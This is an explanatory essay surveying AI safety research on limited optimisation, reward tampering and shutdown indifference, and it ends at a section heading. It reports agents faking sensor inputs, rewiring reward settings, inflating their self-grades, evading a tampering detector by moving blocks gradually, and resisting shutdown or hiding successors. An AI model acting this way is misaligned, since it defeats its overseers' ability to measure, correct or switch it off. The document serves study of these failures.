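A quantilizer can multiply the rate of harm in its base distribution by up to 1/q, so that rate must be low, and good plans must be common enough that q can be fairly large. If people come up with a really useful plan one time in a hundred, q = 0.01 is enough to select it. If they do so only one time in a million, the designers need q = 0.000001, which could turn a one-in-a-million harm rate into a certainty. This limits how far a quantilizer can safely improve on the people it learns from.

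Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. If a harmful plan takes two steps and the agent quantilizes each one separately at q = 0.01, the plan's probability can rise by a factor of 10,000, from one in a million to one in a hundred, for example. With three steps, the upper bound on that plan's probability would reach 1, so it would no longer limit the risk. The agent could instead choose once among complete plans, but the designers would then need a base distribution over such plans that they trust. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

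Operators can also weaken the guarantee by rerunning the agent until it produces something useful. If only one run in ten is useful, the limit on harm rises from one in ten thousand to about one in a thousand.

A base can also look safer than it is because good and bad effects cancel out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides an agent's true performance into the reward the designers wrote down and a part they left out. If the omitted part is never positive and averages no worse than −k in the human demonstrations, a quantilizer loses at most k/q to it. But suppose 99 of 100 demonstrations each do 1 unit of unmeasured good and the last does 99 units of unmeasured harm. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. If the harmful one scores highest on the written reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 copies it every time.

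Carey extends the guarantee to cases in which the unmeasured good has a known upper limit, although a high limit weakens the guarantee. If there is no limit on unmeasured good or harm, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Designers can perhaps set such limits for a narrow task, but setting them is harder for an agent whose actions have many distant effects.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple environments where the written reward was misleading. One rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. In all three, agents trained to maximise the written reward exploited it and did badly on the true measure, while the quantilizers did better.

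The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer did much better than an imitator at controlling the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two environments. The theory gave a guarantee only in Pinball, and even that may not have applied to these quantilizers, because they learned from samples of behaviour and only approximated the ideal rule. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

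### Staying close to a prediction

Developers of language models already use a related safeguard. They start from a model that predicts human text, train it further with reinforcement learning, and penalise it for behaving too differently from the original. Cohen and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that all leading language models were trained this way.

The usual measure of distance between an agent and the original model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages, over the agent's actions, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the agent is to take each action than the original model. If an agent always does something that the original would do one time in 22,000, the divergence is about 10 units, called nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is always at most 4.6 nats from its base.

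Limiting an agent's divergence from the original is sensible if the original is trustworthy, because an agent with a finite divergence can't do anything the original would never do. But a model that predicts people has to assign some probability to things they would never do, because it can't rule them out.

Suppose a model learns from ten years of records of a housekeeper's work, during which it never snowed. Two hypotheses fit the records equally well. One is that the housekeeper always cleans the house. The other is that the housekeeper cleans until the first snowfall and then does whatever maximises a certain reward. The second takes slightly longer to describe, so a careful predictor gives it less weight, but still some. An agent trained to get that reward can behave normally until it snows and then act on the second hypothesis, while diverging only modestly from the predictor.

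Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. After any event that has never happened before, some policy earns almost the highest possible reward while staying fairly close to the predictor. How close it stays depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the reward, and doesn't depend on how safe the housekeeper is. More records help very little, because there is nearly always a simple event that hasn't happened yet.

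The researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained one copy to play a teacher, and an untrained copy played a student. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, but the researchers limited how far the teacher could stray from the original model over a whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring system gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently.

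Most of the divergence came at the start. A teacher was unlikely to fall silent, but after a few silences the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. Empty replies were at least as common in longer conversations with the same total limit as in shorter ones. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per word. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat version about 85 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat version about 89 per cent.

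A silent teacher is hardly a catastrophe, and it doesn't confirm the whole theory. The proof relies on high-reward behaviour being simple because it earns a high reward, whereas silence is simple anyway. The experiment also has little bearing on capped goals, because it limited how far the agent could stray, not how much it tried to achieve. But it does weaken one argument for limited optimisation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that such designs rest on the intuition that an agent needs more optimisation to discover a reward hack than to find the desired behaviour. In this experiment, the agent needed little optimisation to find the hack, and did so under a fairly tight limit.

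### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the predictor with a more pessimistic one. It keeps a set of still-plausible hypotheses about the housekeeper and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the housekeeper would never lock the owners out of the house under one of these hypotheses, that action gets a probability of zero. The assigned probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help.

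If the true description of the housekeeper is in the set, an agent that stays close to the pessimistic predictor stays at least as close to the housekeeper. The designers can discard hypotheses cautiously enough that the true one remains in the set with high probability. Using the pessimistic predictor changes the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do", which blocks the trick with the snow.

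The paper could not test such a predictor because nobody had a practical way to build one at the time. It suggests that a group of separately trained models might approximate one, but expresses reluctance to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the important possibilities.

Even a perfect version would give up some capability. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow performance somewhat better than a human's, but not the best that an advanced agent could achieve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that optimising less strongly in general holds back all of an agent's planning, including harmless plans, and so sacrifices too much performance to be worthwhile. It is more favourable to a short planning horizon, which leaves the agent free to optimise within the time allowed.

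The pessimistic agent would also interrupt people to ask for help, particularly at first. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had already proved that the probability of it asking eventually falls towards zero. A housekeeping robot, for example, would ask about its first snowfall but, after enough winters, would seldom need to ask about snow.

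## Can an agent be kept from tampering with its reward?

Designers can remove an agent's reason to tamper with some parts of its reward channel, but an agent that still wants high reward may tamper with a part they haven't protected. For example, a vacuum cleaner with no reason to rewrite the program that counts its dirt might still tape fluff over the sensor that sends data to the program.

### Two explanations of the same reward

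In Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's magic-box example, two explanations fit the agent's past rewards equally well. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen calls them the distal model, in which reward depends on the number on the box, and the proximal model, in which it depends on the number the camera records.

The test with the piece of paper can refute the distal model, but no test could show that reward follows the box itself, because the agent only receives what comes through the camera. Further tests might show that reward follows the signal in a wire or the contents of a memory cell, but those are even further from the box. Cohen and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to tell a message from what it refers to. People send a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them.

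The designers might hold up the paper themselves and press a button that means "ignore this reward". Cohen replies that this would make the proximal model only slightly more complicated, since reward would then be what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Enough such tricks might make the model too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and Cohen would like people to study whether that is feasible.

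### Six assumptions

This ambiguity is dangerous only if the agent runs the test and can act on the result. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* goes through the six assumptions behind the argument and discusses designs that could violate four of them.

| Assumption about an advanced agent | Designs that could break it |
|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person | None |
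| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Pessimism, quantilizing |
| 3. It has no strong bias towards the intended goal and against the signal | Toy worlds |
| 4. A test that separates the two costs little | Myopia, an end to learning from reward |
| 5. With enough possible actions, it can probably do anything that no theoretical argument could rule out | Physical boxing |
| 6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible | None |

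An agent that was bad at forming hypotheses would be much less useful. For example, it could not treat a depressed patient as well as a human therapist, who has to work out what is causing the depression. An agent that could not outwit people would not be dangerous in Cohen's sense. Some critics also doubt that trained agents try to maximise reward at all. Whether they do depends on what training produces.

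A small calculation shows how the agent's bias and the cost of the test work together. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 points per step, and control of the camera would raise this to 1. The test takes 10 steps, during which the robot earns nothing, so it costs 5 points. If the robot gives the proximal model a probability p, looks N steps ahead and could take control straight after the test, then testing is worthwhile when

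p × 0.5 × (N − 10) > 5

At p = 0.5, the robot runs the test if it looks more than 30 steps ahead. If p is one in a billion, it has to look about 10 billion steps ahead before it runs the test. Designers can therefore deter the robot from testing by giving it a short horizon or a strong enough bias against the proximal model.

### Cohen's doubts about the designs

Cohen designed a pessimistic agent to break assumption 2. It judges each plan by the worst outcome it considers plausible, so it may leave the camera alone even when a test would be informative. A quantilizer may also leave the camera alone, since it seldom does things that people would very rarely do. But Cohen worries that quantilizing limits capability too much, and expects staying close to human behaviour to become far less useful once agents are generally better than people. Cohen also thinks it is hard to be extremely competent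 without deciding sensibly what to learn about.

Toy worlds work by making the proximal model far-fetched. An agent that has only ever seen a chessboard would probably believe that reward comes from winning at chess, because it takes much longer to specify a world in which it is on Earth and a computer simulates chess games and records the winner in a memory cell. Some toy worlds are useful. AlphaTensor, for example, searches a small, artificial space for better ways to multiply matrices.

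At present, though, people have to find the toy problems whose solutions are useful. An agent that understood the real world could eventually find such problems better than people can, so its operators would have little reason to confine it to a toy world. Cohen also expects developers to build agents on ready-made models of the world. An agent that already knows about cameras and computers needs little extra detail to represent the proximal model.

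Myopia makes the test less worthwhile for an agent, but many developers will want an agent that plans for the long term. To stop such an agent from testing, they would have to block every experiment that sacrifices little reward, and Cohen doubts that they could foresee them all.

They could also make the test impossible. Suppose the agent stops seeing its rewards, knows this, and still tries to maximise the rewards it would have received. It can then never find out which model is right, so it maximises an average of the rewards the two models predict, weighted by how likely it thinks each model is. Cohen expects a capable agent to satisfy both models almost completely. It would show the camera a 1 and spend vast resources both on protecting the paper and on raising the number on the box.

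That agent still tampers with its reward. People are safe only because the number on the box is assumed to measure everything they care about. A robot that was unsure whether its reward followed clean floors or its dirt sensor could satisfy both models regardless of what happened to people. It could also no longer refine its understanding of the goal, and Cohen expects few developers to give up continual learning without a good reason.

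Cohen is fairly confident that designers could physically box an agent by sealing it in a room with its operator and adding tripwires that end the episode if anything threatens the seal. But Cohen does not expect this to become common without regulation, because the room would be "a bit of an ordeal to set up".

### Rewriting the reward program

Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into two problems. An agent can change the function that computes its reward or corrupt the information the function receives. They analyse both with causal influence diagrams, which Farquhar and colleagues later used for MONA. If the relevant path of arrows is missing from the diagram, the agent has no reason to tamper, but if the path is present, the agent only might have a reason, because the effect along the path could be zero.

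In one example, an agent on a small grid should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. One setting determines whether each diamond in the goal area earns or loses 1 point, and another does the same for rocks. The agent can flip these settings by standing on certain squares. The settings start out wrong, rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds, but a user corrects them if the agent passes by. An ordinary agent makes both settings positive and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it earns 3 points per step, compared with 1 for doing the task as intended.

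Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent should use its current reward function to score all the futures it imagines. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimization. The agent gains nothing directly from later having a function that gives higher rewards, because it doesn't use that function to compare its plans.

The agent may still have an incentive to protect its present reward function. If the user corrects the settings, the agent will later collect diamonds, which its present function penalises. An agent that takes this into account avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that plans as if its present function would govern all its later actions, even though that may be false. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings. In the example, it passes the user, receives the correction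 and collects diamonds.

A designer has to choose between these versions based on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. The proof for the version that accepts correction also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that reward depends on the state of the world and not on the function's later settings. The first assumption fails if other people can inspect the function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

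Cohen thinks this first kind of tampering is not a real problem for agents that plan with a model of the world. If designers give such an agent its reward function, it doesn't need to learn about the function as something its actions could change.

### Faking the inputs

An agent that optimises its current reward function still has reason to corrupt that function's inputs. In a second grid, the function counts the diamonds in the agent's view of the goal area. The agent can see four squares, and it can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a particular square, like taping a picture to a camera lens. It adds four fake diamonds and walks to the goal area, where the unaltered reward function gives it the highest possible score.

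Cohen considers reward tampering the central problem. An advanced agent with a fixed reward function might create other agents to gain power and ensure that it always receives the highest-scoring observations.

Everitt and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to base reward on the whole history of the agent's actions and observations. The reward function could then withhold reward from an agent that had visited the square with the fake diamonds. They show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function can give reward only while the agent follows that policy. But designers who knew the policy could program the agent to follow it directly.

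Bill Hibbard suggested basing reward on the agent's beliefs instead. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens knows that the diamond isn't real, so the picture doesn't change what it believes about the goal area. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly. If the agent represented being 90 per cent sure of one state over another as (0.9, 0.1), and retraining reversed the order of the numbers, the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. Everitt and colleagues have the agent plan as if it would keep representing the world the way it does now, so that it has no reason to cause such a change itself.

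Cohen objects that Everitt and colleagues' solution works only in a known environment, so people would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand. The objection is strong against rewards based on history, because somebody has to know what each long sequence of actions and observations implies about the world. It seems weaker against rewards based on beliefs, because the agent can learn its own model. But people would still have to work out what the model's internal states mean, and the agent could exploit any state that the reward function interpreted incorrectly. Everitt and colleagues argue only that people could interpret the beliefs in principle.

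Cohen is more hopeful about another of Everitt's designs, in which the agent learns its goal only from the rewards it thinks it would have seen under a fixed, harmless policy. Covering the camera can't change those rewards, so the agent has no reason to try it as a test. However, the agent can never tell from those rewards whether the distal or the proximal model is right, so it keeps some belief in both and maximises an average of the two, as it would if it had stopped seeing its rewards.

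### A sealed room

Physically closing off the reward channel comes with a theorem, though it may seem cruder than these designs. Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, considers every computable explanation of its experience. One explanation is that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, point out that this explanation is true, so AIXI would probably come to believe it and then take control of its reward if it could.

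*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) introduced Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If someone presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens and gives BoMAI a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

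BoMAI tries to maximise its reward only for the current episode. It can't affect the world outside the room until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that episode's rewards, so power outside the room wouldn't help it.

At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the world model it considers most likely and plans the best actions under that model. In some episodes it asks a human mentor to choose the actions instead, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can learn only a finite amount. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of calling the mentor falls towards zero, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

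The room does not solve the whole problem, because BoMAI could have the wrong model of its reward. It might suspect that its reward is the value in one of the computer's memory cells, and that it could trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change that value. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this version of the proximal model fits the past as well as the true model does.

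The designers deal with this by making such models unlikely from the start. They give each model an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the working memory the model needs during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. A model in which reward depends only on the room can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and update it between episodes. A model in which reward depends on outside events has to track them during the episode, which should take more memory. If it takes 20 extra units, a β of 0.5 divides the model's weight by about a million.

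The safety theorem concerns "benign" models, in which BoMAI's actions can't affect the current episode's reward through the outside world. As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

The theorem also assumes that the models BoMAI considers include a true model of the world, and that the policies it considers include the mentor's. To consider so many models, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world many times over, so nobody could build it as described. Cohen and colleagues hope its design features will carry over to agents that people can build.

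The other assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true model. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that, among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. They call this a proof of concept, but it is weak support because it compares models of different environments, while the assumption compares benign and dangerous models of the same environment.

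The theorem also guarantees only that BoMAI is eventually safe. It gives no date by which this happens, and until then BoMAI might act on a dangerous model. A smaller β may not make it safe sooner, because it also reduces the weight of the true model, which needs memory too.

Even a benign BoMAI tries to get a high reward from the operator, so it has an incentive to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this failure by trial and error, because it gives the agent no reason to seek power outside the room. The operator could still do harm by leaving the room and acting on a persuasive but wrong answer, although BoMAI would have no reason to aim for that harm.

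### Judging an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval needs no sealed room and works with ordinary training methods. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues designed it for an agent that can interfere with every source of feedback (*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, 2020). As in MONA, a supervisor scores how good an action is overall, and the agent optimises only for the next score. Unlike in MONA, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, then learns only about the scored action.

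Suppose a robot can either work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or tamper, which the supervisor scores at 0. Tampering adds 10 points to the next score the robot receives. If that score is for the action the robot just took, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the robot learns to tamper.

Now suppose the robot draws the two actions separately and tampers half the time. Tampering then adds 10 points to half of its scores, whichever action it asked about, which raises the average by 5. Questions about working average 1 + 5 = 6 points, and questions about tampering average 0 + 5 = 5. Working stays 1 point ahead however often the robot tampers, so the robot learns to work.

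Uesato and colleagues prove this for a standard method that adjusts a policy a little after each score. If δ is the supervisor's true score, c is the amount that tampering adds, and g is the adjustment that would make the action in question more likely, then

average change ∝ average of (δ × g) + (average of c) × (average of g)

The last term separates into two averages because the robot draws its actions independently. The average of g is zero, since making some actions more likely makes others less likely. Tampering therefore does not affect the average change.

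They tested the method in the simulated 3D world from *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The agent's task is to collect apples, including a large one behind a locked door. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever wrong by more than 10 points.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
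|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

Optimising only for the next approval score prevented most of the tampering. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples, but did not go looking for one. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had secure feedback and so had no reason to tamper. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced the rate from 26 to 12 per cent but did not match secure feedback.

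The supervisor in these tests was a neural network that had learned from secure rewards, and training took about 100 million steps. People could not answer that many questions, and they would also have to judge actions whose results they never saw. Cohen argues that people can't estimate the value of an advanced agent's most creative plans, so an agent that learned from their estimates would be about as capable as one that imitated people. Farquhar and colleagues are more optimistic about this kind of feedback.

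The proof also assumes that tampering changes all scores equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for questions about the same action. For example, a robot might persuade its owner that taping over sensors is a good idea.

Suppose tampering adds 10 points only when the question is about tampering. Working scores 1, and if the robot tampers with probability t, a question about tampering scores 10t on average. At t = 0.5 this is 5, so the robot learns to tamper more. If t is below 0.1, working scores higher, so the robot learns to tamper less. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling may still protect an agent that seldom tampers in this way, but they haven't proved it.

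### Where the incentive goes next

Shortening an agent's horizon doesn't help if the agent can tamper in a single step. Africa and Ting (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They assume that a tampering action that guarantees the highest reward is always available, and that honest work always earns less on average. Under these assumptions, an agent that maximises reward prefers to tamper at every discount rate, including γ = 0.

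They then trained two small language models to do a task and grade their own work. When the grade was also the reward, one model's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. When the reward came from an outside measure, accuracy was about 0.20. Taking the grade out of the reward reduced the gap between grades and accuracy on summaries from about 0.92 to 0.55. The models were still overconfident, but inflating their grades no longer raised their reward.

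Africa and Ting warn that this might not be enough for a model that understands its situation. If developers use its grades to decide whether to deploy it, the model could have reason to inflate them even when they don't affect its reward, and this incentive wouldn't be visible in the training setup.

Obstacles are especially likely to redirect tampering, because the agent still has a reason to tamper. In the experiment with the blocks, the tampering detector went off in 98 per cent of episodes with an ordinary agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained with the detector's penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46 per cent of episodes. Cohen describes a similar problem with a very simple detector. If people never give a reward above 0.9, any plan that the agent expects to earn a reward of 1 must involve tampering. Punishing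 the agent for such plans would teach it to tamper while keeping its reward just below the limit.

The better designs remove the agent's reason to tamper with its reward, and designers can combine some of them. Everitt and colleagues, for example, base rewards on the agent's beliefs and have the agent plan as if its current reward function would stay in force. Under their assumptions, that agent has no reason to rewrite the function or fake its inputs. But nobody knows how to write a reward function that reliably reads an advanced agent's beliefs.

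It is harder to keep an agent from influencing the people who provide the feedback. BoMAI has reason to persuade its operator, and decoupled approval fails if an agent can change a supervisor's opinion of the action it is taking. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that treats what people tell it purely as evidence about what they want. Such an agent has no reason to mislead people, but it might interrogate them forcefully to find out more.

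## Can an agent be made indifferent to how long it runs?

An agent that leaves its reward channel alone may still resist being switched off, because it can't pursue its goal once it has stopped. Designers could remove this motive by building an agent that doesn't care how long it runs. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proved that useful agents will often interfere with their off switch. He then chose one assumption of the proofs to break, and worked with colleagues to develop and test a way to train agents that violate it.

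### Three theorems about a button

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's First Theorem shows that, under six conditions, an agent that would rather keep running will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent that would rather stop will try to cause it. The proof doesn't rely on counting possible goals, so it avoids the objection that designers don't pick goals at random.

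An agent could escape this result by having no preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows that this is rare if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Exact indifference is fragile because the slightest improvement to either option makes the agent prefer that option.

Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It can find between 0 and 5 in either a short run or a long run, and it prefers more facts when the runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

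The Third Theorem concerns how much the agent would give up to prevent a shutdown. Any reasonably patient agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose it is also indifferent between stopping after the first step and running for one more step in which it finds nothing. It would then give up all 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. A more patient agent would give up even more.

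An agent with a shorter horizon will give up less to control the shutdown button, but it still has some incentive to control it unless it has no patience at all. Thornley expects an agent with no patience to be nearly useless. An agent trained with MONA may be an exception, because the overseer's approval supplies the foresight that the agent lacks.

### Choosing a condition to break

Thornley treats the conditions as things designers might change, and asks whether a useful agent could do without each one and whether dropping it would help.

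| Condition | What happens if designers drop it |
|---|---|
| The agent thinks at least one step ahead | It is hard to see how the agent could be useful |
| It prefers a better chance of a better outcome | It can't act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available | Designers could add a correction that keeps running and stopping equally attractive, but earlier work found several flaws in such agents |
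| It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button | Designers could train an aversion to doing so, but it might be too narrow or too weak |
| It is patient | It pays less to control the button, but it is also less useful |
| Its preferences are complete | It could lack a preference about shutdown much more often |

Training an agent not to manipulate its shutdown button, which seems the most natural choice, may not be reliable. An agent that has learned not to block someone's path to the button could still make threats, build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Trainers could punish each trick they thought of, but they wouldn't know whether the agent had learned a general aversion or just a list of forbidden tricks. Even a general aversion might not stop the agent when it saw an unusually good opportunity.

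Thorstad thinks this option deserves more credit. In the First Theorem, nobody has asked the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would prefer to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down could change an agent's choice in a similar way, because the request is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes would dislike ignoring it.

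That criticism is fair to the theorem as a prediction, since many agents may care enough about people to stop when asked. It is less useful to a designer who wants protection in case the agent doesn't. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes training agents to do what people want as a first line of defence, and training them not to resist shutdown as a second. Dropping completeness is meant as a third, in case both fail.

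### Preferences with gaps

People often have incomplete preferences. In one of Thornley's examples, someone has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips improves the mint, but the person may still have no preference between it and pistachio. If they had been exactly indifferent at first, they would now prefer the mint with chips. A lack of preference that remains after such an improvement is called a preferential gap.

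Thornley proposes giving agents a very large gap of this kind. An agent satisfies POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life, from start to shutdown. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

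For an agent whose goal is to make paperclips, the choices might look like this:

| First option | Second option | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Short, 2 paperclips | Short, 5 paperclips | Always 5 |
| Long, 2 paperclips | Long, 100 paperclips | Always 100 |
| Short, 5 paperclips | Long, 2 paperclips | Either, at random |
| Short, 5 paperclips | Long, 100 paperclips | Either, at random |

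The last row would stay the same even if the long trajectory produced a million paperclips. This agent has a terrible goal, but it sees no advantage in running longer to pursue it. An agent that preferred short trajectories would be a poor substitute, because it might misbehave to get someone to switch it off.

POST may also be easier to train than obedience. Trainers can measure how long an agent ran, but whether an action counts as manipulating people depends on complicated human preferences.

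A well-known weakness of incomplete preferences is that they can lead an agent, through a series of trades, to something it likes less than what it started with. Someone with mint chocolate chip ice cream might swap it for pistachio, having no preference between them, and then swap the pistachio for plain mint for the same reason, even though they prefer mint chocolate chip to plain mint. An agent that noticed this danger might fill in the gaps in its preferences to protect itself, which would undo the design.

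Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing plain mint once it has given up the chocolate chips. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, supports this position with theorems, against John Wentworth and David Lorell's argument that agents with preferential gaps choose strategies worse than others available to them. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past options affect a present choice. Thornley answers that designers only need such behaviour to be possible. That seems right, but designers would still have to train agents to stick to their plans.

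Like Thornley's work, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies incomplete preferences to the shutdown problem, but it starts from a model in which an AI assists a person who can order it to shut down.

### From choosing at random to leaving the button alone

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that choosing at random between short and long trajectories would not lead an agent to resist shutdown half the time, because an agent in the real world can never choose its exact lifespan. Whatever it does, it might stop early or late. Resisting shutdown only changes the odds, and usually takes some time or energy.

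A test question in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference. An AI has to summarise a legal case, and its summary will be scored from 0 to 10. It can spend some of its time writing a script that makes a later shutdown more likely, which leaves less time for the summary.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
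|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script. A neutral agent never gives up points to change how likely each run length is. It compares its options separately for each possible shutdown time, and it doesn't write the script because doing so would lower its score by 2 points at either time.

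POST by itself covers only choices between definite trajectories, so Thornley and colleagues need further assumptions to derive neutrality. They first extend POST to gambles, assuming among other things that the agent's preferences are never circular. They then assume that an agent won't give anything up to shift the odds between outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, if an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the staff to bias the wheel.

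They expect training to teach capable agents this second habit, because breaking it is wasteful. An agent that chooses its lifespan at random, and later gives up resources to change the odds, could have used those odds at the start, when doing so required no resources. If resisting shutdown always uses up resources, a neutral agent will never resist.

This is a positive argument for safety, one of the five tests of a lever, but it depends on that last condition. Suppose a robot vacuum cleans best under a heavy sofa, where its owner can't reach the switch. Going there improves its cleaning however long it runs, so a neutral robot goes there, and its owner has trouble turning it off. Neutrality also doesn't determine what an agent does when resisting shutdown wouldn't make it any worse at its task.

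POST also doesn't prevent an agent from building other agents. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* assumes that shutting down an AI should include shutting down its tools and "children". In a comment on the work by Cullen and colleagues, Thornley accepts that a POST agent would create helpers if that looked good enough for every length of run. But exact copies would also be neutral about how long they run, and an agent that wanted a successor without that neutrality would probably have to set up a training process, which people could watch for. Thornley adds that the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide its helpers to avoid an early shutdown.

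An agent that is indifferent to how long it runs might still hide the successors it builds, because a hidden successor could go on making paperclips after people had switched the original agent off. The original would value those paperclips whatever its own lifespan. A commenter on Thornley's earlier post, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, considers the hope that such an agent would build its successor openly, because in cases where people don't shut things down, they would let the successor do as it liked. The commenter doubts that designers should rely on such unlikely cases.

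### A reward for variety

Ordinary training tends to produce an agent that always picks the length with the highest reward. To train POST instead, Thornley and colleagues use Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same task many times in a series, and each time it picks a length it has already used often, it earns less. In run number i of the series, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

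λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of this length. Dividing by m makes short and long runs comparable.

Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent always collects as much as it can for the length it picks, so that c/m = 1. If it keeps choosing long runs, the rewards on offer change as follows:

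| Run | Earlier choices | Reward for a long run | Reward for a short run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Long | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | Long, long | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 4 | Long, long, long | 0.85 | 1.17 |

An agent that always chooses the long run earns 3.70 in total over four runs, while one that tosses a fair coin before each run earns about 4.01 on average. Over 64 runs, the first agent earns about 19 and the second about 67. The agent can't alternate between short and long runs because it can't see or remember which lengths it chose before. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is therefore to choose each length equally often at random, and to do as well as possible in the time available.

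### Coins in a small maze

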